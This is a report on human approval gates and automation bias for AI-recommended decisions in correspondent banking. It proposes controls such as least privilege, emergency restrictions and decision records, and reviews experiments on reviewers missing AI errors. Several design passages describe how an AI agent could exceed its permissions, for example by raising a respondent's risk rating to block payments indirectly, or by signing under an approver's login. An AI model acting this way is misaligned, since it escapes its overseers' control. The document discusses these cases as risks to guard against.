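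Many approval systems ask for a reason only when the user overrides a recommendation, which makes agreeing easier than overriding. Asking for a reason in both cases removes that difference and gives the respondent bank a better explanation if the decision goes against it. A useful format is to name the fact that mattered most and the strongest fact on the other side, with a page number for each.

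Approvers will be tempted to copy old reasons or have a language model write them. The form can block pasted text, but a determined approver will get around that. JPMorgan Chase recommends reviewing patterns of approval, modification and override for signs of rubber-stamping. Forty approvals with nearly identical reasons would be one sign.

### Separating duties and limiting the AI's permissions

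Separation of duties means that no one person can take a decision from start to finish. The analyst who checks the file should not approve it, and whoever configures the AI system should not approve its recommendations or control the release software. A relationship manager may supply information about the respondent but should not be an approver if their bonus depends on the account. Small banks that lack the staff for this could borrow an approver from another part of the group, or at least have internal audit review cases in which one person filled two roles.

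An AI agent should not count as one of the two people in a two-person gate. The FSB told firms in its draft guidance to treat AI as "synthetic employees", but CNA reports that the FSB dropped the idea from the final version, which warns that agents do not reason like humans. JPMorgan Chase had also advised against the term. An agent also cannot answer to a regulator for its signature.

The AI system also needs technical limits, because it might not follow an instruction not to close accounts. JPMorgan Chase recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its approved purpose requires. A drafting tool needs permission to read the respondent's documents and write to a draft folder, but not to change an account's status, a payment limit or a sanctions filter.

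A bank uses SWIFT's Relationship Management Application (RMA) to control which other banks may send it messages. If it withdraws a respondent's authorisation, the respondent can no longer send it payment instructions over SWIFT, even though the respondent's account remains open. The Basel guidelines' definition of correspondent banking excludes the mere exchange of messaging capabilities such as RMA keys. A bank that copied this definition into its approval policy could therefore require approval to close an account but not to withdraw the messaging authorisation on which the account depends.

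An agent may also be able to change an account indirectly. Suppose it has no access to payment limits but can update a respondent's risk rating, and a payment filter blocks dollar transfers for any respondent rated "very high". The agent can then block those transfers by raising the rating. To prevent this, the bank has to trace what each field triggers and deny the agent write access to any field that affects payments. The agent can propose a new rating in the draft file instead.

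The release software should accept only a decision that carries the required signatures, names the respondent and the exact change, and matches the version of the file that the approvers saw. Signing should require something an AI agent cannot supply, such as a physical security key. Otherwise, an approver's AI assistant could open the file, fill in the reasons and sign under the approver's login.

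These permissions can become outdated. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' capabilities can change when they receive new tools or prompts. A technician who connects the drafting tool to the payment system to fetch transaction data may give it write access by mistake. The bank should test the limits after every new connection by instructing the agent to make a forbidden change in a copy of the system.

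### An emergency restriction that lapses

The emergency route proposed here lets a duty officer impose a temporary restriction at any hour without prior approval. The officer chooses from a short list of restrictions, such as holding one customer's payments or suspending one product, which does not include ending the correspondent relationship.

The restriction lapses after 72 hours unless an approver other than the duty officer confirms it. The approver can also narrow it or lift it early. The software reminds the approver and a deputy, and removes the restriction if neither acts. A confirmed restriction needs the usual two signatures to last beyond a fixed date.

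If the restriction lapses by default, the correspondent has a reason to review the case, since delay would otherwise mainly hurt the respondent. But a missed reminder could let a dangerous payment through, so a lapse should never release funds that the law requires the bank to freeze, or individual payments that staff are still investigating.

The AI system can alert the duty officer and propose a restriction, but it cannot impose one, because a false alarm that suspends a whole service could affect thousands of people before anyone notices. Letting the system impose restrictions itself would be faster, perhaps by an hour on a Sunday night, but ordinary screening software can already hold individual suspicious payments during that hour.

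Without further limits, staff could effectively end the relationship with a respondent by imposing one emergency restriction after another. A second restriction on the same grounds should therefore need two approvers. The contract with the respondent should also exempt emergency restrictions from its notice periods, or the duty officer may put the bank in breach by imposing one.

In its response, JPMorgan Chase proposes circuit breakers that halt or constrain a malfunctioning AI agent, whereas the emergency restriction limits a respondent's payments. A correspondent needs both. If it discovers that its drafting tool has been misreading ownership charts, it should stop the tool but leave the respondents' accounts alone until someone has rechecked the files.

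### The decision record

JPMorgan Chase recommends keeping records from which a firm can reconstruct who authorised each material action and under what scope. SAFR also covers what firms should record at every decision, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*. Neither gives a list of fields for correspondent banking. The following list is a design proposal:

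- the respondent's legal name, its identifier and all affected accounts
- the exact change, when it starts and when it expires
- the ground for it, such as a legal order, failed due diligence, a risk judgement or a commercial reason
- the version and settings of the AI system, its recommendation and any score
- copies of all documents the system received, including those it did not cite
- the analyst's corrections
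- compliance's objections and the answers to them
- each approver's name, role, provisional view, final decision and reasons
- the time at which each approver opened and signed the file
- the respondent's reply, or the reason for not seeking one
- what the release software changed, and when
- any conditions and the date of the next review

The length of time a reviewer had a file open is crude evidence of how much thought they gave it. Twenty seconds is too short for much thought, but a file that was open for forty minutes may have been sitting behind an email.

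Sealing means storing the record with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone later changes a word, the code no longer matches. Staff can still correct mistakes by adding a new entry. Any report of suspicious activity belongs in a separate, restricted part of the record, so that nobody accidentally reveals it when the respondent asks for an explanation.

### One respondent through the gate

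In March 2028, Marava Bank, an invented bank in an invented Pacific island state, applies to a correspondent in Frankfurt for a euro account. By then the new EU rules on senior management approval apply. On the broader reading of Article 76(5), the new rules on meaningful human intervention apply too.

**Onboarding.** Marava applies on Monday 6 March and expects about 300 payments a month, mostly hotel receipts and fuel imports. At 09:40 on Tuesday, the AI system finishes the file and recommends acceptance at medium risk. According to the file, an independent auditor has tested Marava's financial crime controls. On Thursday at 14:20, the analyst, Krüger, opens the cited report and finds that it covers only the annual accounts. She corrects the file, signs it and runs the system again. The system now rates Marava high-risk but still recommends acceptance.

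Yilmaz, a compliance officer, signs her challenge at 10:15 on Monday 13 March. She asks for a visit within three months and an independent test of Marava's controls by 15 December. On Wednesday, Albrecht, a member of senior management, reads the fact sheet and the main documents. At 11:05 she records a provisional view in favour of acceptance with Yilmaz's conditions, then opens the recommendation and signs at 11:30. Hoffmann, the head of financial crime compliance, signs at 16:10, and the release software opens the account a minute later. The law requires Albrecht's approval, while the bank's own rules require Hoffmann's. If Krüger had not opened the auditor's report, both would probably have approved Marava based on a test that never took place.

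**Restriction.** At 18:30 on Friday 15 September, a newspaper reports that police have raided a fuel importer that banks with Marava and are questioning one of Marava's directors. At 18:50 the system alerts the duty officer, Peters, and recommends ending the relationship with Marava. Peters reads the article and at 19:10 suspends Marava's payments for fuel imports but lets hotel receipts continue. The suspension will lapse at 19:10 on Monday.

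On Monday morning, Krüger asks Marava for an explanation. Marava replies at 14:45 that it has frozen the importer's account and that the director has stepped aside. It also sends details of its four other fuel customers, and Yilmaz finds nothing against them. Albrecht and Hoffmann approve a 90-day block on the importer's payments and let the other customers pay for fuel again, signing at 17:20 and 17:50 respectively. Because the 72-hour limit began on a Friday evening, the bank had only one working day to decide. It could set the limit in working days instead, but then the islands might run short of fuel while Frankfurt is closed for the weekend.

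**Proposed exit.** On Tuesday 16 January 2029, the system recommends ending the relationship because Marava has not supplied the test of its controls. Krüger finds that Marava sent it on 4 December and someone filed it under another respondent's name. This removes the original ground for the exit, but the test shows that Marava has been updating its sanctions lists only once a month. Yilmaz now supports an exit on the basis of risk, which makes the decision a matter of judgement.

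The Frankfurt account is Marava's only euro account, so the case goes to the committee. Albrecht and Hoffmann each record a provisional view before seeing the recommendation. Albrecht favours keeping Marava, and Hoffmann favours ending the relationship. On 26 January, Marava writes that it has bought software that will update the lists daily from April. On Thursday 1 February, the committee votes four to one to keep the relationship but bar payments for Marava's new corporate customers until Marava passes a second test, due on 31 May. Seidel, the executive who is the bank's named officer, signs at 11:40, and the release software applies the new limit at 11:42.

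If the committee had chosen an exit, the software would have scheduled the closure for the end of the contractual notice period, and Article 36(2) would have required the bank to document its decision. The bank keeps the same record even though Marava stays. It includes Hoffmann's vote against and his reason, that Marava had promised better screening once before. If the second test goes badly, the committee will have to answer that objection.

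## How often a human approver catches a wrong recommendation

Nobody appears to have measured how often bankers catch a wrong AI recommendation about a respondent bank. Researchers in other fields have given deliberately wrong advice to radiologists, physicians, military cadets and members of the public, and the effects ranged from mild to very large. These experiments are more useful for identifying when a reviewer is likely to fail than for predicting how often it will happen.

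### Two ways to miss an error

Researchers separate errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem the system did not raise. If the Frankfurt committee had dropped Marava Bank over the misfiled test, it would have made an error of commission. The London manager made an error of omission when she approved the respondent from an AI-written file that left out two nested relationships.

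Errors of omission are probably harder to prevent because they leave nothing on the page to check. Experiments often measure only errors of commission, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own design.

That experiment also measured the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, or rejecting good advice from a machine. It compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. An approver who overrode every recommendation would catch every wrong one but be no use to the bank, so a catch rate means little unless the bank also knows how often its approvers reject correct recommendations.

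### Reviewers in finance and compliance

The published work closest to a correspondent's due diligence covers tools that help staff investigate money laundering. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six experienced investigators at a large financial technology company rated suspicious activity reports that an AI system had drafted. They scored the drafts' completeness at 70 per cent and the time saved at 61 per cent. An investigator has to notice whatever a draft leaves out, but these ratings do not measure how often investigators do so.

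*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month in which three analysts used a live system to look for money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts. The system picked out suspicious accounts, and a language model explained each alert in writing. The yield, broadly the share of alerts that proved worth pursuing, rose from 61 to over 89 per cent, and the analysts said the explanations made the alerts easier to sort. The system may have chosen better alerts, but if the analysts' own verdicts determined the yield, persuasive explanations could also have raised it without making any verdict more accurate.

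The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested bankers more directly in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants, for a loan or for a job, and earned more if the chosen applicants performed well. One group decided alone. Another had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a system that used both and favoured men and Germans.

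The researchers warned people using the discriminatory system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but these people were just as likely to follow its advice as others were to follow the fair system's. Neither group followed the advice closely. Even when the system clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

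The discriminatory system still shifted choices against women and Italians, so reviewers can reject much of a system's advice and yet be influenced by its bias. A correspondent's approvers might override many recommendations and still become more likely to end relationships in one region because the model overstates its risk. The experiment did not test whether bankers notice a false statement in a file.

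The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer. When the employer's interests conflicted with their own view of what was fair, they put the employer first. In correspondent banking, that attitude could make approvers less alert to mistaken decisions to end a relationship, which mostly harm those outside the bank.

People who already work with AI may also question it less. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which managers responded to an auditor's valuation of a patent. Managers whose companies used AI accepted a value nearly 20 per cent closer to the auditor's figure when the audit evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. For a real patent, the gap would have been worth about $1.05 million. The experiment measured how far managers trusted the evidence, not whether they could tell good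 evidence from bad.

### Planted errors in medicine

Medical researchers can plant an error and compare a reviewer's answer with a known diagnosis, so they have measured the effect of wrong advice more precisely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each looked. The researchers simulated a new AI product that suggested ratings, and the radiologists believed it was real. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

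According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

Later trials used real language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was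 14 percentage points. If it came entirely from the three cases with faulty recommendations, the errors lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is. Correct advice greatly improved their chances of making a correct decision, but they did significantly worse with incorrect advice than with none.

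Some experiments find smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI generally improved pathologists' performance, and automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7 per cent of cases. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were correct.

Some of this variation comes from the choice of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked at nine studies that found automation bias. Five used online workers, who had no stake in the outcome and a reason to finish quickly. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work. This is encouraging for banks, although the radiologists in Dratsch's study were also experts and still followed a lot of bad advice.

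Court decisions are slower and may resemble a banker's work more closely. Judges in the first randomised trial of a tool that assesses defendants' risk followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many of the recommendations were wrong, and a bank can't learn this about its own system by tracking only how often its approvers agree with it.

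There is less evidence on omissions, where the AI fails to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a study in which the AI wrongly cleared some mammograms that showed cancer. The median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and readers looked at these images less often and for less time. An approver may likewise spend less time on the page that discloses nested relationships if the AI's summary does not mention them.

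Withholding a system's uncertain recommendations can create a similar problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding uncertain advice from clinicians reduced the overall harm from automation bias but led them to miss more cases. If a bank's system makes no recommendation on part of a file, it would be safer to state that on the screen than to leave a blank that the approver may read as a clean result.

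### When adding a person improves the result

An approver who catches some errors may still make the final decisions worse by also overriding good advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but slightly worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27) on tasks that involved choosing between set options, as an approver does.

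People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was 73 per cent accurate on both. People classified bird images with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI's advice.

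Nobody knows whether bankers or AI systems are better at correspondent banking decisions, and the answer may vary by task. A system may be more reliable at copying 300 facts from a respondent's documents, while a banker may be better at judging whether a restriction would control the risk. That would favour giving each the part it does better instead of having both make the whole decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this division of labour, but only three of the experiments they reviewed had tried it, and the gain (g = 0.22) was not statistically significant.

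Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference on average. In September 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues offered a reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalyses the same studies. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the range of plausible values included zero.

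This comparison is correlational because none of the experiments varied feedback directly. Still, it makes sense that people can't learn which explanations to trust if they never find out which were wrong. Approvers in correspondent banking get little of this feedback, least of all about mistaken exits.

### Why a fluent rationale can hide an error

Suppose a system recommends an exit and explains that the respondent's payments to a neighbouring country doubled in March, that smugglers use the route, and that the respondent answered questions about the increase in two lines. All of this is true, but the answer was short because it referred to an attached contract, which the system never opened. The contract shows that the government had bought fuel in bulk. The system's rationale seems complete, so the approver has no obvious reason to look further.

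A language model can write an equally confident paragraph whether it has read the whole file or half of it. A human analyst who has not understood a document often writes vaguely about it. An approver who has learned to treat clear writing as a sign of careful work may trust the model's prose too much.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible, and research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people using fluent AI assistance felt they understood a lot but learned the least. However, none of the studies identified in *Augmentation or erosion?* had directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias. The physicians given faulty ChatGPT recommendations did badly, but so did Dratsch's radiologists, who saw only a suggested category.

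Explanations can also help when they are easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* summarises the research as finding that they reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can increase it otherwise. An approver can check "the auditor's report covers only the annual accounts (page 4)" in a minute, but might need a day to check "the respondent's control environment shows persistent weaknesses".

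### Remedies

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held participants in a simulated flight task accountable for different things. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. In a later thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins still found surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automated systems.

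How carefully approvers decide also seems to depend on what they have to answer for. Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) concluded that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify how they decided to someone whose views they don't know. When people know what the audience wants, they tend to supply it. A named officer who is answerable mainly for keeping a bad respondent bank knows that ending the relationship is the safe choice. A bank would probably get more careful decisions by asking approvers to explain what they checked, for exits as well as for approvals.

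*Trusting the Tool* lists judging a case before seeing the advice among the measures that reduce over-reliance in experiments. *Stuck on Suggestions* illustrates the risk that people who have committed themselves to a view will cling to it when the advice is right. The order may also matter less than supporters of this measure hope. In a 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion. People may also resist the measure. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

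The physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, but planted errors still misled them. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial did not include any. Approvers can learn from a course that a system makes mistakes and still not recognise which file contains one.

In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI were given six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues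 together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

A bank could copy the traffic light by having other models rate each recommendation about a respondent. Those models would need the original documents, because a model given only the draft is unlikely to detect what it left out. A green light on a wrong recommendation might make the approver less careful than no light would.

The evidence is mixed on whether giving approvers more time helps them catch wrong recommendations. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. It may have made the resulting errors more severe, but there were too few cases to be sure. The effort needed to correct an error may matter more than the total workload. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction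 took extra work. If an approver can accept a recommendation with one click but needs a memo and a meeting to reject it, the bank should expect fewer rejections, whatever the quality of the recommendations.

In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test whether handing tasks to generative AI lowers auditors' motivation and so harms their later judgement. If it does, a manager who no longer writes any part of a file may also read it less carefully.

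### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the policies also make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human reviewer appears to provide protection, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for a bad system onto the staff who use it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then open both to public review.

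EDPS (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, likewise finds many common assumptions about human oversight too optimistic. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the possibility that human oversight mainly makes people feel better about a system. It asks, for example, how often doctors who are right in 80 per cent of cases could spot the wrong answers when overseeing a medical AI that is right in 90 per cent.

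The problem Green describes could arise at a correspondent bank. Suppose the bank's model overstates the risk of small island states. The bank might hesitate to let the model close accounts on its own, but it may feel safe doing so with a human approver, even if the approver has no way to tell that the country score is too high. The approver's signature then makes the closure look like a considered judgement about that particular respondent.

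The main argument for keeping the requirement is that people do catch errors in some settings. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written by researchers, mentions child welfare experts in the United Kingdom who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. The traffic-light trial also shows that good design can measurably improve a review. If well-designed oversight can work, dropping the requirement would remove a real safeguard.

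This answers the claim that oversight always fails, but it does not meet Green's demand for evidence. The same opinion piece describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked, and it argues that the EU's AI Act should mandate tests of human oversight. Article 76(5) of the new anti-money laundering regulation requires a person to intervene meaningfully, but it does not require the bank to show that its approvers can find errors. Green's criticism seems right on this point, and a bank could address it by testing its approvers before relying on them.

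### How far this carries to senior bankers

A decision about a respondent bank can take weeks, while the physicians in Pakistan had about twelve minutes per case. The extra time should help if the approver uses it to review the file. A senior manager who spends ten minutes on the file at the end of a three-week process is in much the same position as those physicians.

An approver's seniority protects less against wrong recommendations than it appears to. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than novices, but they were experienced in the task itself. A senior manager may have run a business for years but seldom read an audit of sanctions screening. An analyst who has read dozens of these audits may be the better reviewer, even though only the manager can accept the risk for the bank.

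Each radiologist also had the mammogram on the screen and could see the evidence needed to correct the suggestion. A bank approver, by contrast, often sees a summary written by the system that makes the recommendation, and has to open other documents to find out what the summary left out. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often bankers would miss an omission.

Real errors are also much rarer than planted ones. If five approvers share 2,000 reviews a year equally and the system is wrong in 2 per cent of them, each approver sees about eight wrong recommendations in 400 reviews. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw 12 in 40 images. People tend to check less when a system is nearly always right, so approvers could be less likely to catch the remaining mistakes of a better system.

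Finally, many decisions about respondents have no correct answer, unlike the rating of a mammogram. Two careful bankers can agree on every fact about a small Pacific bank and still disagree about whether to keep it. The experiments are therefore most informative about whether an approver would catch false or missing facts in a file, which a bank can also measure itself with seeded test cases. They are much less informative about whether an approver would recognise that a recommendation to exit is unreasonable when the facts behind it are accurate.

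## What a second approver adds

A second approver gives a correspondent bank another chance to catch a wrong recommendation. Anyone who wants to bribe or pressure the bank also has to win over two people. Both benefits depend on the approvers judging the case independently. In flight simulators and hospitals, a second person has often added little, because both people used the same information or each relied on the other. The strongest evidence in favour of a second approver comes from mortgage lending, where the second approver had different incentives from the first.

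### How often both approvers miss an error

Suppose each approver misses a wrong recommendation with probability m, and their misses have correlation r. At r = 0, the approvers miss errors independently of each other. At r = 1, they always miss the same ones. The probability that both miss is:

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The chance that two approvers both miss an error is the chance that two independent approvers would both miss it, plus an extra chance because approvers tend to miss the same errors. If each approver misses 30 per cent of wrong recommendations, two independent approvers both miss 9 per cent. Two approvers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 both miss 19.5 per cent.

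| What happens to a wrong recommendation (m = 0.3) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approvers miss it | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| Only one catches it | 42% | 21% | 0% |
| Both catch it | 49% | 59.5% | 70% |

A second approver lowers the miss rate by (1 − r)·m(1 − m), where m is each approver's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 halves the benefit, from 21 percentage points to 10.5.

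Approvers who never speak to each other can still have correlated misses, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose each approver misses 10 per cent of the easy errors and 50 per cent of the hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each approver misses 30 per cent of errors overall, and both miss 13 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if their misses were independent.

A shared AI summary can raise the correlation much further. Suppose the summary leaves out the decisive page in a fifth of the wrong recommendations, and neither approver opens the original documents. Both will then miss that fifth. If each also independently misses an eighth of the rest, each misses 30 per cent overall and both miss about 21 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.6. A third approver with the same summary would reduce the share missed by everyone only to about 20 per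 cent.

These figures are illustrative. No bank appears to have published how often its approvers miss errors in respondents' files, or how often two approvers miss the same error.

### The cost of requiring agreement

Requiring two approvals also makes a bank refuse more sound respondents. If each approver wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them and the approvers err independently, the bank refuses 19 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it refuses 14.5 per cent. Approvers who tend to make the same mistakes therefore cause fewer wrongful refusals, but they also catch fewer errors.

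A committee that settles disagreements between approvers can reduce the number of sound applications refused. The 19 per cent refused is made up of 1 per cent that both approvers refuse and 18 per cent on which they disagree. The committee could prevent most of these refusals, but it would have to hear nearly one in five sound applications.

Requiring a second signature for an action makes that action rarer. At onboarding, it keeps out more bad respondents but also more sound ones. At exit, it prevents some mistaken closures but lets some bad respondents stay longer. If a bank requires two signatures to accept the Tongan bank but only one to drop it, both rules disadvantage the Tongan bank.

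A two-signature rule for exits also does not help when the system wrongly recommends keeping a respondent, because nobody proposes an exit that would need signing. In the tiers proposed earlier, a single approver confirms recommendations to keep a respondent.

### Evidence from flight crews and hospitals

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) tested whether a second person makes people less likely to trust a faulty automated aid. Skitka writes in *Automation*, her report to NASA on this research, that 48 students flew a simulated aircraft alone and 96 flew in pairs. An aid announced events and told them how to respond, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that their gauges and map were always right. In each pair, the pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot shared the monitoring and worked through multiplication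 problems that imitated a co-pilot's other duties.

On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure. The average was over half of the wrong instructions, but pairs should have followed less than a third if the co-pilots had checked as carefully as the pilots and independently of them.

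The multiplication problems may have made the co-pilots less useful, but a senior manager who approves files between meetings is also distracted. Training worked better than adding a person. Students who had learned about both types of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after normal training. However, they missed as many unannounced events, so the training would be less help to an approver whose AI summary leaves something out.

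Hospitals have used second checks for decades, often requiring two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checking reduces errors or harm. Only three were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double checking, another found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.

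Nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney rarely double-checked doses independently, even though the hospital's policy explained how. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The policy required an independent double check, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect, for 3,563 of them. The nurses did this for 36 doses, or 1 per cent. For more than 92 per cent, the second nurse checked after the first had shared information such as which drug it was.

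The medication error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Truly independent checks were too rare for the observers to tell whether they reduce errors.

The results were better when the double check was optional. When nurses chose to have one, they made 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 when they didn't. They may have asked for help when they were unsure, and a colleague who knows that someone is unsure probably checks more carefully. A bank could likewise let an approver ask for a second opinion on a case that needs only one signature.

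In a randomised simulation with planted errors, seven of the 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check found the errors, against two of the 22 pairs assigned to single-check. The second check seems to have helped, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, replied to the 2019 review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, defending independent double checks as long as hospitals use them judiciously. A gate that requires two signatures only on weightier decisions is similarly selective.

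### Bribery and pressure

Two-person approval should make bribery harder. If a quarter of officials would do a favour for a bribe and each decided independently, both officials would agree in only one pair in sixteen.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the effect of adding a second decision-maker with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could offer money to an official, who could accept it and then do the briber a favour. The favour gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. The public's loss fell either on other participants or on a donation to Doctors without Borders. In some versions, two officials decided together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto the favour.

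Bribery succeeded 25 per cent of the time with one official, 47 per cent with two who each received the full bribe, and 42 per cent with two who split it. Correlation between the two officials' choices cannot alone explain the increase, because bribery would have succeeded only 25 per cent of the time even if they had always made the same choice. Deciding together must have changed what people were willing to do. Schikora's analysis of the messages suggests that arguments about profit displaced concern for others.

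Corruption was easier in the game than it would be in a bank. The officials played ten rounds with the same briber, had the same financial interest and faced a small fixed cost instead of a risk of dismissal or prosecution. Even so, two approvers who stand to gain from the same deal and can settle it privately may offer less protection than one.

Results differ when the second person is on the briber's side. In *Do two bribe less than one* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), requiring two people to decide had no effect when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Lambsdorff, in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, includes the four-eyes principle among six examples of anti-corruption practice that can be costly, ineffective or counterproductive.

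None of these experiments tested pressure from a superior, which is probably a more common problem in a correspondent bank than bribery. A second approver could help by giving the first a reason to refuse. A manager whose boss wants a profitable respondent accepted can say that compliance also has to sign and will ask about the missing audit. This only works if the boss has no influence over compliance.

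### When each approver relies on the other

Diffusion of responsibility means people feel less responsible for a task when others share it. The business approver may skim the file, expecting compliance to read it, and compliance may assume the business knows its own customer. Psychologists call the resulting loss of effort social loafing. Skitka describes a 1989 experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors when spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

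Even a modest loss of effort can cancel most of the benefit of a second approver. Suppose a single careful approver misses 30 per cent of wrong recommendations, but two approvers who rely on each other each miss 40 per cent. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 28 per cent of wrong recommendations get past both, only slightly fewer than get past the single approver.

In an AI-assisted gate, each approver can assume that both the system and a colleague have checked the ownership chart. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who felt that the automated aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. This was only a correlation, so the errors may have had another cause.

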